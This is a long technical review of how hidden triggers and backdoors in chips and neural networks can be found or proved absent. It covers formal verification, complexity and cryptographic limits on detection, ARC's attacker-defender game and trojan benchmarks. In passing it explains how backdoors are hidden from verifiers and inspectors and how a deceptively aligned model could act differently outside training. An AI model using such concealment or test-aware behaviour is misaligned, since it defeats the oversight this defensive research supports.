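UCI targeted the class of trojans that stay inactive during testing, though its designers never stated this. The Leon3 backdoor fell outside that class because its gates were active in tests without doing harm. HaTCh defines its class exactly, but this does not justify the choice of class, and the filler trojan is an example of what can lie outside it.

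Sturton and colleagues also offer a reply to their own argument, which is to fully specify and verify just the modules that matter most for security, if those are simple enough. Verifying the logic that controls supervisor mode would have exposed their backdoor without a proof about the rest of the processor.

This reply is strong because a property describes a forbidden effect, so the proof covers every trigger for that effect, whether it is a 64-bit number, a sequence or a counter. The defender does not have to guess how attackers build triggers. But the proof excludes only that effect. One of the trojans in the BlueChip experiment let a program read and write any memory address without entering supervisor mode, so the engineer would need another property for memory protection. For a processor, a list of such properties can cover a lot, because attackers mostly want privileges, memory or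 secrets, and the manual has rules about who may have them. To rule out a trojan that occasionally multiplies incorrectly, the engineer would need a specification of multiplication.

### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

A trained network is a fixed mathematical function, so proofs about it are possible too. Take the earlier example of a neuron that detects a five-token phrase, which outputs

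*z* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ + *x*₅ − 4.5)

where each input lies between 0 and 1, and suppose the network misbehaves whenever *z* is above 0. Verifiers calculate bounds on what each neuron can output. If every input stays between 0 and 0.1, the sum is at most 0.5, so *z* is always 0 and the verifier has proved that this region contains no trigger. If the inputs can take any value from 0 to 1, the sum can reach 5 and *z* can reach 0.5. The proof fails, and a search finds the trigger, for example at five ones.

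The first result is a local guarantee, which applies only near a given input. Ruling out a trigger requires a guarantee over all inputs, because a verifier could prove the local guarantee around a million ordinary inputs to this network and the trigger would still be there.

In larger networks, the calculated bounds become looser with every layer, so a verifier may fail to prove a true property. It then splits the problem into cases, such as one where a given neuron is on and one where it is off. A hundred undecided neurons have about 10³⁰ on/off combinations, though good tools can discard most of them early.

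Researchers compare verifiers at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. In the latest round, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe, 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. These are some of the benchmarks:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The certificate is valid in every state within set bounds |
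| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | The label is the same throughout a box around a sentence and its rewordings |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays the same if selected pixels change slightly |

The tool α,β-CROWN won the 2025 neural network verification competition, as it had the year before. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it solved 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples.

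The controllers' certificates come closest to what someone looking for a hidden conditional needs, because they cover the whole range of allowed inputs, but the controllers are among the smallest networks. VGG-16 is far larger, but its properties concern small changes to particular images, and some let only one pixel vary. The Post-it note in *BadNets* changes many pixels by much more than 1/255, so such a local proof would not rule out that trigger.

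Language models are much further from being verified. The vision transformers in the table have two or three layers and about a hundred-thousandth as many parameters as an eight-billion-parameter language model. The sentence classifiers take as input a list of numbers that a separate, unverified network computes from each sentence. A trigger phrase could therefore change those numbers enough to put them outside the verified box, where the proof does not apply.

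Verifiers can also make mistakes. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues recorded five wrong or unsupported answers from the second-placed tool and 55 from one that estimates bounds from samples instead of proving them. Some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another because of rounding. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, exploited rounding errors to hide a backdoor from a verifier. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the network as it runs.

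### Proving that there is no backdoor

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) combines proof with statistics to rule out a class of triggers in small image classifiers. These triggers are patches of a fixed size and position that change the network's answer to a chosen label. For a random set of *K* images, a verifier tries to prove that no single patch, whatever its pixels, changes the answer to that label on all of them.

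If a patch works on a fraction θ of images, it works on all *K* images in a set with probability θᴷ, in which case the proof for that set must fail. With θ = 0.9 and *K* = 5, this probability is 59%. If the proof succeeds for 20 independent sets, a patch that works 90% of the time is almost certainly absent, since all 20 proofs would succeed with a probability of only about one in 57 million if it were present. This is far better evidence than 20 clean tests, because each proof covers every possible pattern in the patch. But the proofs do not cover a faint pattern spread over the whole image, so the defender still has to justify considering only patches.

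Equivalence checking has a counterpart when the attacker changes a network's architecture. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) compares such a backdoor to a trojan gate, because the attacker adds a computational branch that stays inactive until the trigger appears. In one experiment it describes, researchers reset all the weights and retrained the network on clean data. The added branch still worked 96.2% of the time, while an ordinary *BadNets* backdoor worked less than 2% of the time.

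An inspector could look for an extra branch by comparing the delivered network's structure with the published architecture. However, a compromised compiler can insert the branch later, when it translates the network into code for a particular machine. Childress and colleagues consider formal verification promising but say scale and complexity are obstacles, particularly when the compiled network differs from its source. Even a network that matched the published architecture exactly could contain a conditional in its trained weights.

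### Turning explanations into proofs

A verifier that assumes no structure in a network has to consider a huge number of cases. Someone who understands how the network works might be able to prove the same thing with far fewer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using one-layer transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list.

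The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on every list. If each number has 64 possible values, there are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers and about 10³⁶ lists of 20. A shorter proof uses the model's mechanism. If the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies whatever it attends to, it gives the right answer whenever the other numbers cannot interfere enough to change the result. One calculation of the worst possible interference then covers many lists.

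The researchers wrote 102 versions of such proofs and applied them to models from 151 training runs. Shorter proofs tended to guarantee less accuracy, but a more faithful account of the mechanism gave better guarantees. The main difficulty was the part of the weights that looked like noise, because a proof has to assume the worst case for anything it does not explain, and many small worst cases added up.

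That assumption makes the approach attractive for finding hidden conditionals. A conditional in the unexplained part cannot go unnoticed, because the proof already counts that part as possible error. But a guarantee of average accuracy is too weak to rule one out. A proof of 99.9% accuracy over 16.8 million lists allows about 16,800 wrong answers, and one is enough for a trigger. The guarantee would have to reach 100% or concern a specific payload.

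In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to networks that learn a mathematical operation on permutations. Their proof ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of the same networks gave no useful guarantee, which suggests trying to write a proof is a good way to find gaps in an explanation. All of these networks are tiny, and their correct outputs are easy to define.

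### AI-written proofs

Formal proofs used to require years of expert work, and AI has greatly reduced that effort. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), whose authors include Gross and Agrawal. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

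Nobody has to read all those lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, trusted proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the model try again. AI can also help build verifiers. Ladner and colleagues report that two people using Claude Code built Vibecheck, which came second in VNN-COMP 2026, over two months.

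EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the library proofs as guaranteeing a normal exit, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them. The proofs rule out any trigger that crashes one of these programs within the computing environment they model. But a program with a backdoor that recognizes a secret string, returns a wrong result and exits normally would still satisfy the theorem. The processor model also assumes that the chip behaves correctly.

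"Does not crash" is an unusually easy property to state, and the project could start from existing test programs. In other projects, stating the property is often the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the model of the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but others have had similar experiences. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* mentions a mistake in the trusted definitions used to check the mathematics behind a system called VEIL. The mistake weakened one of the theorems. A proof checker cannot catch such a mistake, because the weaker theorem may still be true.

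### Properties nobody can write down

As Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, puts it, "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify". For a language model with a hidden conditional, the natural one is

for every prompt *x*, *M*(*x*) is not in *B*

where *M*(*x*) is the model's response and *B* is the set of responses it must never give. The formula is simple, but nobody can define *B*. Whether a piece of code is sabotage or an honest mistake depends on what the user wanted and what the model was trying to do, and "the model has no goal its developers would reject" does not even refer to particular responses. Cheaper proofs do not help with this.

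A developer could use a second network to determine which responses belong in *B*. The property would then be exact, and a much more powerful verifier might someday prove it. But the proof would only show that the second network never flags a response. That network could have blind spots or a hidden conditional of its own, and an attacker could choose a payload that it doesn't flag.

Partial specifications are more useful for the software around a model. A developer can specify that an AI agent must not send data outside a company or delete a file without approval, and then try to prove that the program carrying out the agent's commands enforces this. The proof can allow for any output from the model, so that it holds for every trigger, as the supervisor-mode proof does, although it shows nothing about the network itself.

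A developer can also demand proofs about what a model produces. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. If a sleeper agent had to supply a proof of memory safety with its code, it could not insert memory-safety flaws, even when the prompt gives the year as 2024. It could still leave out a password check that the specification didn't require. Nobody has a comparable specification for the advice a model gives in ordinary conversation.

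## Proved limits on detecting hidden triggers

If a developer had an exact definition of the behavior a model must never show, finding a trigger would be a precise mathematical problem. It would be much the same problem for a neural network as for a chip, because both apply a fixed series of simple operations to an input of limited length.

### Finding a trigger as a satisfiability problem

A satisfiability problem is to decide whether any assignment of 0s and 1s to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. An engineer can turn the search for a trigger into a satisfiability problem by adding a wire to the circuit that carries 1 whenever the payload runs, then checking whether any input sets that wire to 1. Conversely, an engineer can build a circuit for any formula that runs its payload on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. A method that could always tell whether a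 circuit has a working trigger could therefore solve every satisfiability problem.

Hidden triggers are no easier to detect in neural networks than in circuits, because neurons can act as logic gates. When *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, a neuron that outputs max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) is an AND gate, and one that outputs 1 − *a* is a NOT gate. These two gates are enough to build any logic circuit.

Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The P versus NP question is whether such a method exists. Most researchers believe that none does, but Maier (2026) reported in late November, in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, that nobody had proved it.

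AI systems have settled some related questions this year. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that satisfiability takes exponential time in the worst case, but Cook (2026) reported in October, in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, that it does not. OpenAI's new algorithm runs in roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) time for *n* variables, which is less than exponential but still far more than polynomial (Aaronson, 2026, *Podcast about the Topic*). The algorithm will not help anyone find a trigger, because it tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which no computer could store, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). That result concerns circuits that add and multiply,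 and it leaves open whether satisfiability can be solved in polynomial time.

### Worst cases and typical cases

If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every satisfiability problem, but most problems in practice could still be easy. A SAT solver easily finds a trigger made of 64 fixed bits, but nobody knows a feasible way to find one that fires only on an input with a particular SHA-256 hash. An attacker can use a hash, but ordinary training does not favor triggers that are hard to find, so the worst case is a poor guide to what it produces.

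Even when a trigger is impossible to find, an inspector may still be able to tell that a network has a backdoor. A traffic-sign classifier does not need to compute a cryptographic hash, so an inspector who found that calculation could reject the network. To avoid this, the attacker needs a backdoored network that looks like a clean one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible in some cases. If digital signatures are secure, no efficient tester who can only run a classifier will find an input on which the backdoored version differs from the original. If certain problems about lattices or random graphs are hard, then for some simple training methods even an inspector with the weights and training data cannot distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones.

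These assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP. Cryptography needs problems that are hard in nearly every randomly generated case, while P ≠ NP would guarantee only that hard cases exist. A practical algorithm showing that P = NP would break the assumptions. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) mentions bank transactions and nuclear secrets among the many other things at risk. Individual assumptions could also fail even if P ≠ NP. In early December 2026, the news listing *Math* (AIAIAI.FYI) carried reports that Anthropic's Claude had found a new approach to problems in quantum-resistant cryptography, much of which relies on lattices. It is unclear whether this approach affects the lattice problem behind the theorem.

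### A game between attacker and defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. Their defender does not have to decide whether a network contains a trigger somewhere. It examines one input at run time, when the input arrives, and decides whether that input is the trigger. They study functions that answer 0 or 1, and the game goes as follows:

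1. The attacker chooses a class member *f*, the original function, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees *x*\* and chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but the two may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

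The defender can read the whole function and run it on further random inputs. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere, call either one the original, and use an input on which they disagree as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell the backdoored function from the clean one.

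The attacker must choose the original function before seeing the trigger *x*\*, and this order matters too. Take the class of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. If the attacker saw *x*\* first, they could choose an original that outputs 1 on *x*\* and a "backdoored" function *f*\* that outputs 1 somewhere else. This would remove a backdoor instead of adding one, and the defender would almost always see a function that outputs 0 on the given input, whether or not the function was backdoored. Under the actual rules, *f*\* nearly always has to output 1 on *x*\*. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can then win almost every game by flagging any input that gets a 1.

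### Defenders with unlimited computing power

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the answer depends almost entirely on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Functions that output 1 for all numbers above some threshold have VC dimension 1. They can give any single number either label, but no threshold gives 3 a 1 and 5 a 0. Functions that output 1 inside some interval have VC dimension 2, because they can label any two numbers freely but cannot label three increasing numbers 1, 0, 1. Learning a function takes more examples when its class has a higher VC dimension.

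Let *d* be the VC dimension and ε the fraction of inputs that the backdoor may change. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender loses between ½(*d* − 1)ε and 15*d*ε of the games, with both bounds capped at 50% because any defender can win half the games by guessing. With *d* = 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, the best defender loses between 0.05% and 1.5% of games. If the backdoor may change one input in 999, no defender can do better than guessing.

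*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that *d* is similar to the number of parameters in a neural network. If *d* is eight billion, the proof guarantees 99% confidence only for backdoors that change the network's output on fewer than about one input in 12 trillion. The defender does best against the rarest triggers, which random testing is least likely to hit, because the attacker supplies the trigger and the defender does not have to find it.

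### Why relearning exposes the trigger

The defender cannot trust the suspect function's answer on the given input, but can try to predict what the original would have answered:

1. Run the suspect function on a sample of random inputs and record its answers.
2. Learn a new function from these examples, and use it to predict the answer on the given input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
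4. Flag the input if the vote disagrees with the suspect function's answer.

Suppose again that *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, and each sample contains 200,000 inputs. The chance that a sample includes any input the attacker changed is at most 20%, so most of the new functions learn only from answers the original would also have given. With that many examples, a classical learning method has an error rate of at most about *d*/200,000, or 0.5%. The majority of the new functions will therefore usually predict the original's answer, which differs from the backdoored function's answer on the trigger.

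Larger samples would make each new function more accurate, but they would also pick up the backdoor more often. The defender can satisfy both requirements only if ε is far below 1/*d*. The argument also requires a random trigger, because a new function with an error rate of 0.5% is still wrong on some inputs, and an attacker who could choose the trigger could pick one of those.

No other strategy can do much better, because the attacker can use *d* inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The attacker labels them at random and then flips the trigger's label. The result is still a random labeling, so it doesn't reveal which label changed.

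Relearning is one of two strategies in the paper. In the other, the defender draws a random function from those close to the suspect one and compares the two functions' answers. The guarantee is slightly weaker, but Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising for real networks, partly because a defender could approximate it by varying the existing weights instead of training from scratch.

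### Defenders with limited computing power

The classical learning method takes exponential time, so the proof does not provide a usable defense. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defense exists whenever the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that a polynomial-time program can use random examples to produce, with high probability, a function with a low error rate. The defender can use such a program in step 2.

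Defense does not always require learning. In a large collection of random functions, any two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a near-copy of the original and the defender wins. But no program can learn a random function from examples. This gap between defense and learning has been proved for programs that can consult a shared source of random answers, and is conjectured for ordinary programs.

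Their main negative result is that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size circuits, which ARC describes as essentially as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exists, which is a way of rewriting circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two circuits that behave identically.

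In the proof, the original function's outputs look like random bits to anyone without a secret key. The backdoored function differs only on the trigger, where it gives the opposite output, and obfuscation hides this special case. An efficient defender cannot predict the correct output for the trigger, so the wrong output looks equally plausible.

This result is much stronger than one about searching for a trigger, because the defender already has the trigger and the complete circuit and still cannot recognize the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power would almost always win this game, because the backdoor changes only one input in 2ⁿ, where *n* is the length of the input in bits. The circuit contains the information needed to recognize the trigger, but extracting it takes too long.

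### Decision trees

For some classes of functions, a defender can detect triggers very well by looking at how the function computes its output. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time, and each bit's value determines which bit it checks next, until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. Christiano and colleagues prove that when all inputs are equally likely, a defender can flag triggers by counting the bits checked on the path to the leaf.

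Suppose the original and backdoored trees each have at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches any particular leaf 17 or more questions deep with probability at most 1/131,072, so it reaches one of these deep leaves less than 1% of the time. If both trees needed at most 16 questions for the trigger, they would disagree on every input that follows the same two paths, which is at least one input in 2³², or about 4.3 billion. So if the backdoor changes a smaller fraction of inputs, at least one of the paths must be longer than 16 questions. The original's path is rarely that long, so the long path is almost always in the backdoored tree. Flagging any input that needs 17 or more questions therefore works at least 99% of the time and takes no longer than running the tree once.

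Christiano and colleagues call a defense like this "mechanistic". It resembles the search for rarely used circuitry in chips, and they describe an example by Thomas Read that shows how such a search can fail. With products for AND and sums for OR, take the clean formula *x*₃*x*₄ and the altered formula

((*x*₁ + *x*₄*x*₂)*x*₂ + *x*₄*x*₃)*x*₃

The altered formula simplifies to *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₃*x*₄, so the two formulas differ only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for any number of inputs. With 65, the formulas differ on one input out of 2⁶⁵, but every gate in the altered formula receives every combination of values at least one-eighth of the time. A defender watching individual gates would see nothing unusual when the trigger arrived. FANCI would still flag the altered formula, because FANCI measures effects on the final output, and flipping *x*₁ changes that output for only one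 in 2⁶⁴ input combinations.

The paper suggests rewriting formulas before checking them, but it leaves open whether an efficient defense exists for formulas in general. Formulas correspond to circuits with few layers, so an answer could matter for neural networks, which also compute each output in a limited number of layers.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The theorems so far involve an attacker. If nobody planted the conditional, the more relevant question may be whether a network's behavior always has an explanation that someone could check. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states a version of this question as a mathematical conjecture. It starts from a suggestion by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that whenever an apparently outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

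ARC's conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate's inputs can be worked out from its outputs. Suppose a circuit has 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits, and has the surprising property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. If a circuit with *n* = 10 behaved like a random shuffle, each of the roughly one million inputs ending in ten zeros would have a one in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also does. About 1,024 of them would be expected to do so, and the chance that none would is around one in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that inverts every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

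The conjecture says that there is a fast checking program which takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some advice makes the program accept;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The advice is meant to point out the structure that explains the property. It does not have to be a proof or be understandable to people.

Let *T* be any circuit that outputs 1 when its input is a trigger. ARC describes how to build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of bits, *x*, *y* and *z*, and inverts *z* unless *T*(*x*) = 1. If *z* starts as all zeros, it stays all zeros only when *x* is a trigger. The reversible circuit therefore has the surprising property exactly when no trigger exists.

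The conjecture allows the program to accept some circuits that lack the property. This matters for certifying networks because a circuit with a planted trigger is not a random circuit, so the program could accept every such circuit and still meet the 99% requirement. A much stronger version of the conjecture would require the program to reject every circuit without the property. The absence of a trigger would then always have a short, checkable proof, which is equivalent to NP = coNP, and most complexity theorists doubt that.

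ARC hopes to estimate how often a trained network would do something catastrophic, without needing an example. This would be weaker than a certificate. A trained network predicts text far better than a random one, which is also a surprising property. If that property has an explanation that a program can use, the program might be able to make the estimate. A conditional that arose in training should then have some structural cause that the explanation could include. However, the conjecture is only that such advice exists, and it provides no way to find it.

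The conjecture appears to be still open. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) derives a stronger version from it using an extra assumption. Proving or refuting the conjecture could be extremely hard. ARC suspects that if it is true, it cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Since NP = coNP would make it true, a refutation would normally prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. The exception would be if random reversible circuits had the surprising property much more often than a random shuffle would. Hilton thinks this is very unlikely, but says ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if it were the case.

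In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a member of ARC writes that the group does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding and using such structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

### Networks from ordinary training

If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can detect every backdoor that an untrusted supplier might plant. Typical backdoors may still be detectable, and several of the methods in earlier sections found planted ones. The result also does not show that training creates undetectable conditionals by accident. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuit. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out what its parts do.

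The positive results are also hard to apply to ARC's main concern, deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it recognizes that it is in training, and behaves differently elsewhere. Such a conditional would probably be rare enough to satisfy the VC-dimension theorem, because training would tend to remove one that was triggered often. But the theorem also assumes a random trigger, and this one would depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation.

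If ordinary training led one network to behave well only when it saw signs of a test, relearning might reproduce the problem, because new networks trained on its answers could learn the same rule. Their votes would then agree with the suspect network's output on the trigger, and the defender would not flag it. A mechanistic defense might avoid this by recognizing the process by which the model concludes that it is not in training. Nobody has proved that such a defense works for neural networks, and rare activity alone would not identify that process, since many harmless parts of a language model are also rarely active.

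Unlike the defender in the game, a developer has access to the training process. In the circuit theorem, a defender with the attacker's original secret key could easily recognize the trigger by computing the correct output and comparing it with the actual output. Training data and copies of the network saved during training might similarly reveal a conditional that the finished weights obscure. ARC plans to record structure as a network acquires it, because obfuscation could make analysis of the finished weights hopeless in the worst case. That plan is still far from a working method, and it would not help someone who receives only the finished weights.

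## What benchmarks and red-team exercises show

The theorems about undetectable backdoors concern the best possible attacker. Researchers mostly use planted trojans to test detectors against ordinary attackers, so a detector's score depends partly on how realistic those trojans are.

### Trust-Hub and its audit

Most chip researchers take their test cases from Trust-Hub, a public collection in use for more than a decade. It contains 106 altered designs based on encryption cores, microcontrollers, serial ports and other circuits, usually with a clean version for comparison.

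In 2023 Krieg, in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, audited 83 of these designs, after some of them had behaved oddly in experiments. Krieg assumed a malicious vendor whose altered core has to work as a direct replacement for the clean one, and checked each design against four criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | Designs that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The original circuit and the trojan both do what their specifications describe | 8 |
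| Maliciousness | The trojan does harm, and the attacker can activate it | 75 |
| Stealthiness | Nothing gives the trojan away, such as extra files, extra connections or accidental activation | 34 |
| Persistence | The trojan is still there after synthesis and routine optimization | 46 |
| All four | | 3 |

The counts are totals of Krieg's ratings of individual designs, which cover 82 designs rather than 83. The three designs that met every criterion were an RSA encryption core, a memory controller and a bus interconnect.

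AES-T800 is a typical failure, meeting only the maliciousness criterion. This encryption core should leak part of its secret key after receiving four particular inputs in a row. The altered version has five extra source files and an extra output. If the buyer leaves that output unconnected, the synthesis program may delete the whole trojan as useless circuitry. Krieg simulated the design before and after synthesis. Before synthesis, the trigger fired after the fourth input, as documented. After synthesis, it fired as soon as the chip came out of reset, regardless of the inputs, because the code had led the synthesis program to use latches, which can change whenever their inputs do, instead of flip-flops, which change only on a clock tick.

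Three out of 83 is a strict count. Ten of the serial-port designs fail the correctness test because the clean circuit cannot send data, but their trojans work and stay hidden. A researcher could still use those designs to test a program that looks for suspicious gates. Krieg was lenient on persistence, however, and counted a trojan as persistent once it had survived the first stage of synthesis.

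### How a broken trojan can raise a score

Trojans that are always on are easy to catch because ordinary tests can reveal their payloads, and trojans that can never turn on may be easy to catch too. Many of Trust-Hub's netlist trojans were placed automatically. Krieg used a SAT solver to search for inputs that would trigger them, and in almost every case it found none. If no input can trigger a trojan, its trigger signal is always 0. The signal's inputs can then have a control value of exactly zero, which FANCI would flag at any cutoff. UCI and HaTCh would keep such circuitry on their lists however many tests the designer ran. All three methods would get full credit for finding trojans that no attacker could use.

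Triggers that are impossible to set off also lower the score of a method that tries to set them off, since each one counts as a miss. The MERO paper avoided this by discarding such triggers beforehand.

According to Krieg's overview of earlier work, the evaluations of FANCI and VeriTrust used Trust-Hub circuits from families in which no design passed the audit. Both methods may still detect working trojans, and FANCI caught every stealthy backdoor in the 2013 contest. Krieg did not rerun any detectors, so nobody knows how much these flaws changed the published scores.

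### Classifiers trained on Trust-Hub

Flawed test cases matter more for machine-learning detectors because these detectors learn from them what a trojan looks like. In January 2026, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou tested such detectors on 30 Trust-Hub netlists in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*. All of these netlists that Krieg had rated failed the audit.

Their main classifier combines many small decision trees and uses five features of each gate: the number of inputs feeding the logic two levels before it, its distances to the nearest storage element in each direction, and its distances to a chip input and to a chip output. The netlists have 56,959 gates, of which 358 belong to trojans. The researchers trained the classifier on a random 60% of the gates, used 20% to choose a cutoff, and tested it on the remaining 20%.

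The test set had 72 trojan gates. The classifier found 50 of them and also flagged 54 harmless gates, which gives a precision of 48% (the share of flagged gates that were trojans) and a recall of 69% (the share of trojan gates it found). It classified 99.33% of gates correctly, slightly below the 99.37% that a program would achieve by never flagging anything.

A random split also makes the task easy, because gates from the same trojan end up in both the training set and the test set. Whitten and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with whole circuits and then whole families of circuits held out. F1, in the table below, combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as a perfect score:

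| Held out for testing | F1 |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all gates | 0.57 |
| One serial-port circuit at a time | 0.80 |
| One whole family of circuits at a time | 0.03 |

The classifier scored highest on the serial-port designs, but 11 of them appear twice, in versions for two manufacturing processes. When the researchers held out one version, the other, nearly identical one was usually still in the training set. The classifier had mostly learned what trojans look like in circuits it had already seen. When the researchers held out a whole family, it found about 5% of the trojan gates, and only one in 40 of the gates it flagged was part of a trojan.

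More detailed descriptions of each gate may help a lot. Whitten and colleagues cite SALTY, another group's detector, which uses 125 features. When tested on trojan families left out of its training, it found 98.5% of trojan gates and cleared 98.1% of harmless ones. Those families still came from Trust-Hub, so the result doesn't show how well SALTY would work on trojans from another source.

The study mainly aimed to compare ways of explaining to an engineer why the classifier had flagged a gate. Two standard methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision, but their feature rankings for the same decisions agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.30. Another method shows the engineer the most similar gates from the training data. These examples supported the classifier's decision 96.5% of the time overall, but only 75.3% of the time for trojan gates.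 Any of these explanations might help an engineer dismiss a false positive, though the researchers did not test them with engineers. The explanations would not make the classifier work on an unfamiliar family of circuits.

### Tests in which the circuit may be clean

Nearly every Trust-Hub test case contains a trojan whose location researchers already know, whereas a real inspector does not know whether a circuit contains one. In *The Seeker's Dilemma*, Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues (2024) describe detection as a game of hide-and-seek in which the hider may have hidden nothing, and they built a set of test circuits in which some have no trojan.

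The researchers started with eight small public circuits and 100 trojans for each. They then used a logic-optimization program to rewrite the infected circuits in 18 ways that rearranged the gates without changing what the circuits do. They rewrote the clean circuits in the same ways and did not publish which circuits in the final set contain trojans. Anyone testing a detector sends its answers to a judge, who returns the score.

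HW2VEC, a neural network that classifies circuits from their structure, detected nearly all the trojans in the original circuits. On the rewritten circuits, its detection rate ranged from 0% to 80%, depending on the circuit and the rewriting method. Its training set contained 26 infected circuits and 11 clean ones. When the researchers added 16 clean circuits, the rate fell to between 0% and 20%, because the network became more likely to classify any circuit as clean. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Sarihi, Patooghy and colleagues, 2024) also reports that HW2VEC wrongly flagged rewritten clean versions of three circuits 80%, 40% and 45% of the time.

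This suggests that HW2VEC had learned features of the original files that had little to do with trojans. Before the rewriting, a straight line on a plot of two summary measures could separate clean circuits from infected ones, but afterward the two groups were mixed.

To combine both kinds of error, Sarihi and colleagues use the score

(1 − *FP*) / (1/α + *FN*)

where *FP* and *FN* are the false positive and false negative rates, and α is how many times worse it is to miss a trojan than to accuse a clean circuit. With α = 10, a perfect detector scores 10, and one that never flags anything scores 0.91. HW2VEC scored 3.33 with its original training set and 1.66 with the extra clean circuits. DETERRENT, which generates test inputs, scored 1.31. The researchers' own test generator did best with 5.55, but their own program had also designed the trojans.

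Rewriting a circuit does not affect the test generators, because its function stays the same, but the generators need a golden model, a trusted version of the design to compare against. A weakness of the blind test is that its clean designs are public, so a participant could run an equivalence check against them, which the buyer of an unfamiliar core could not do.

### Larger designs and rarer trojans

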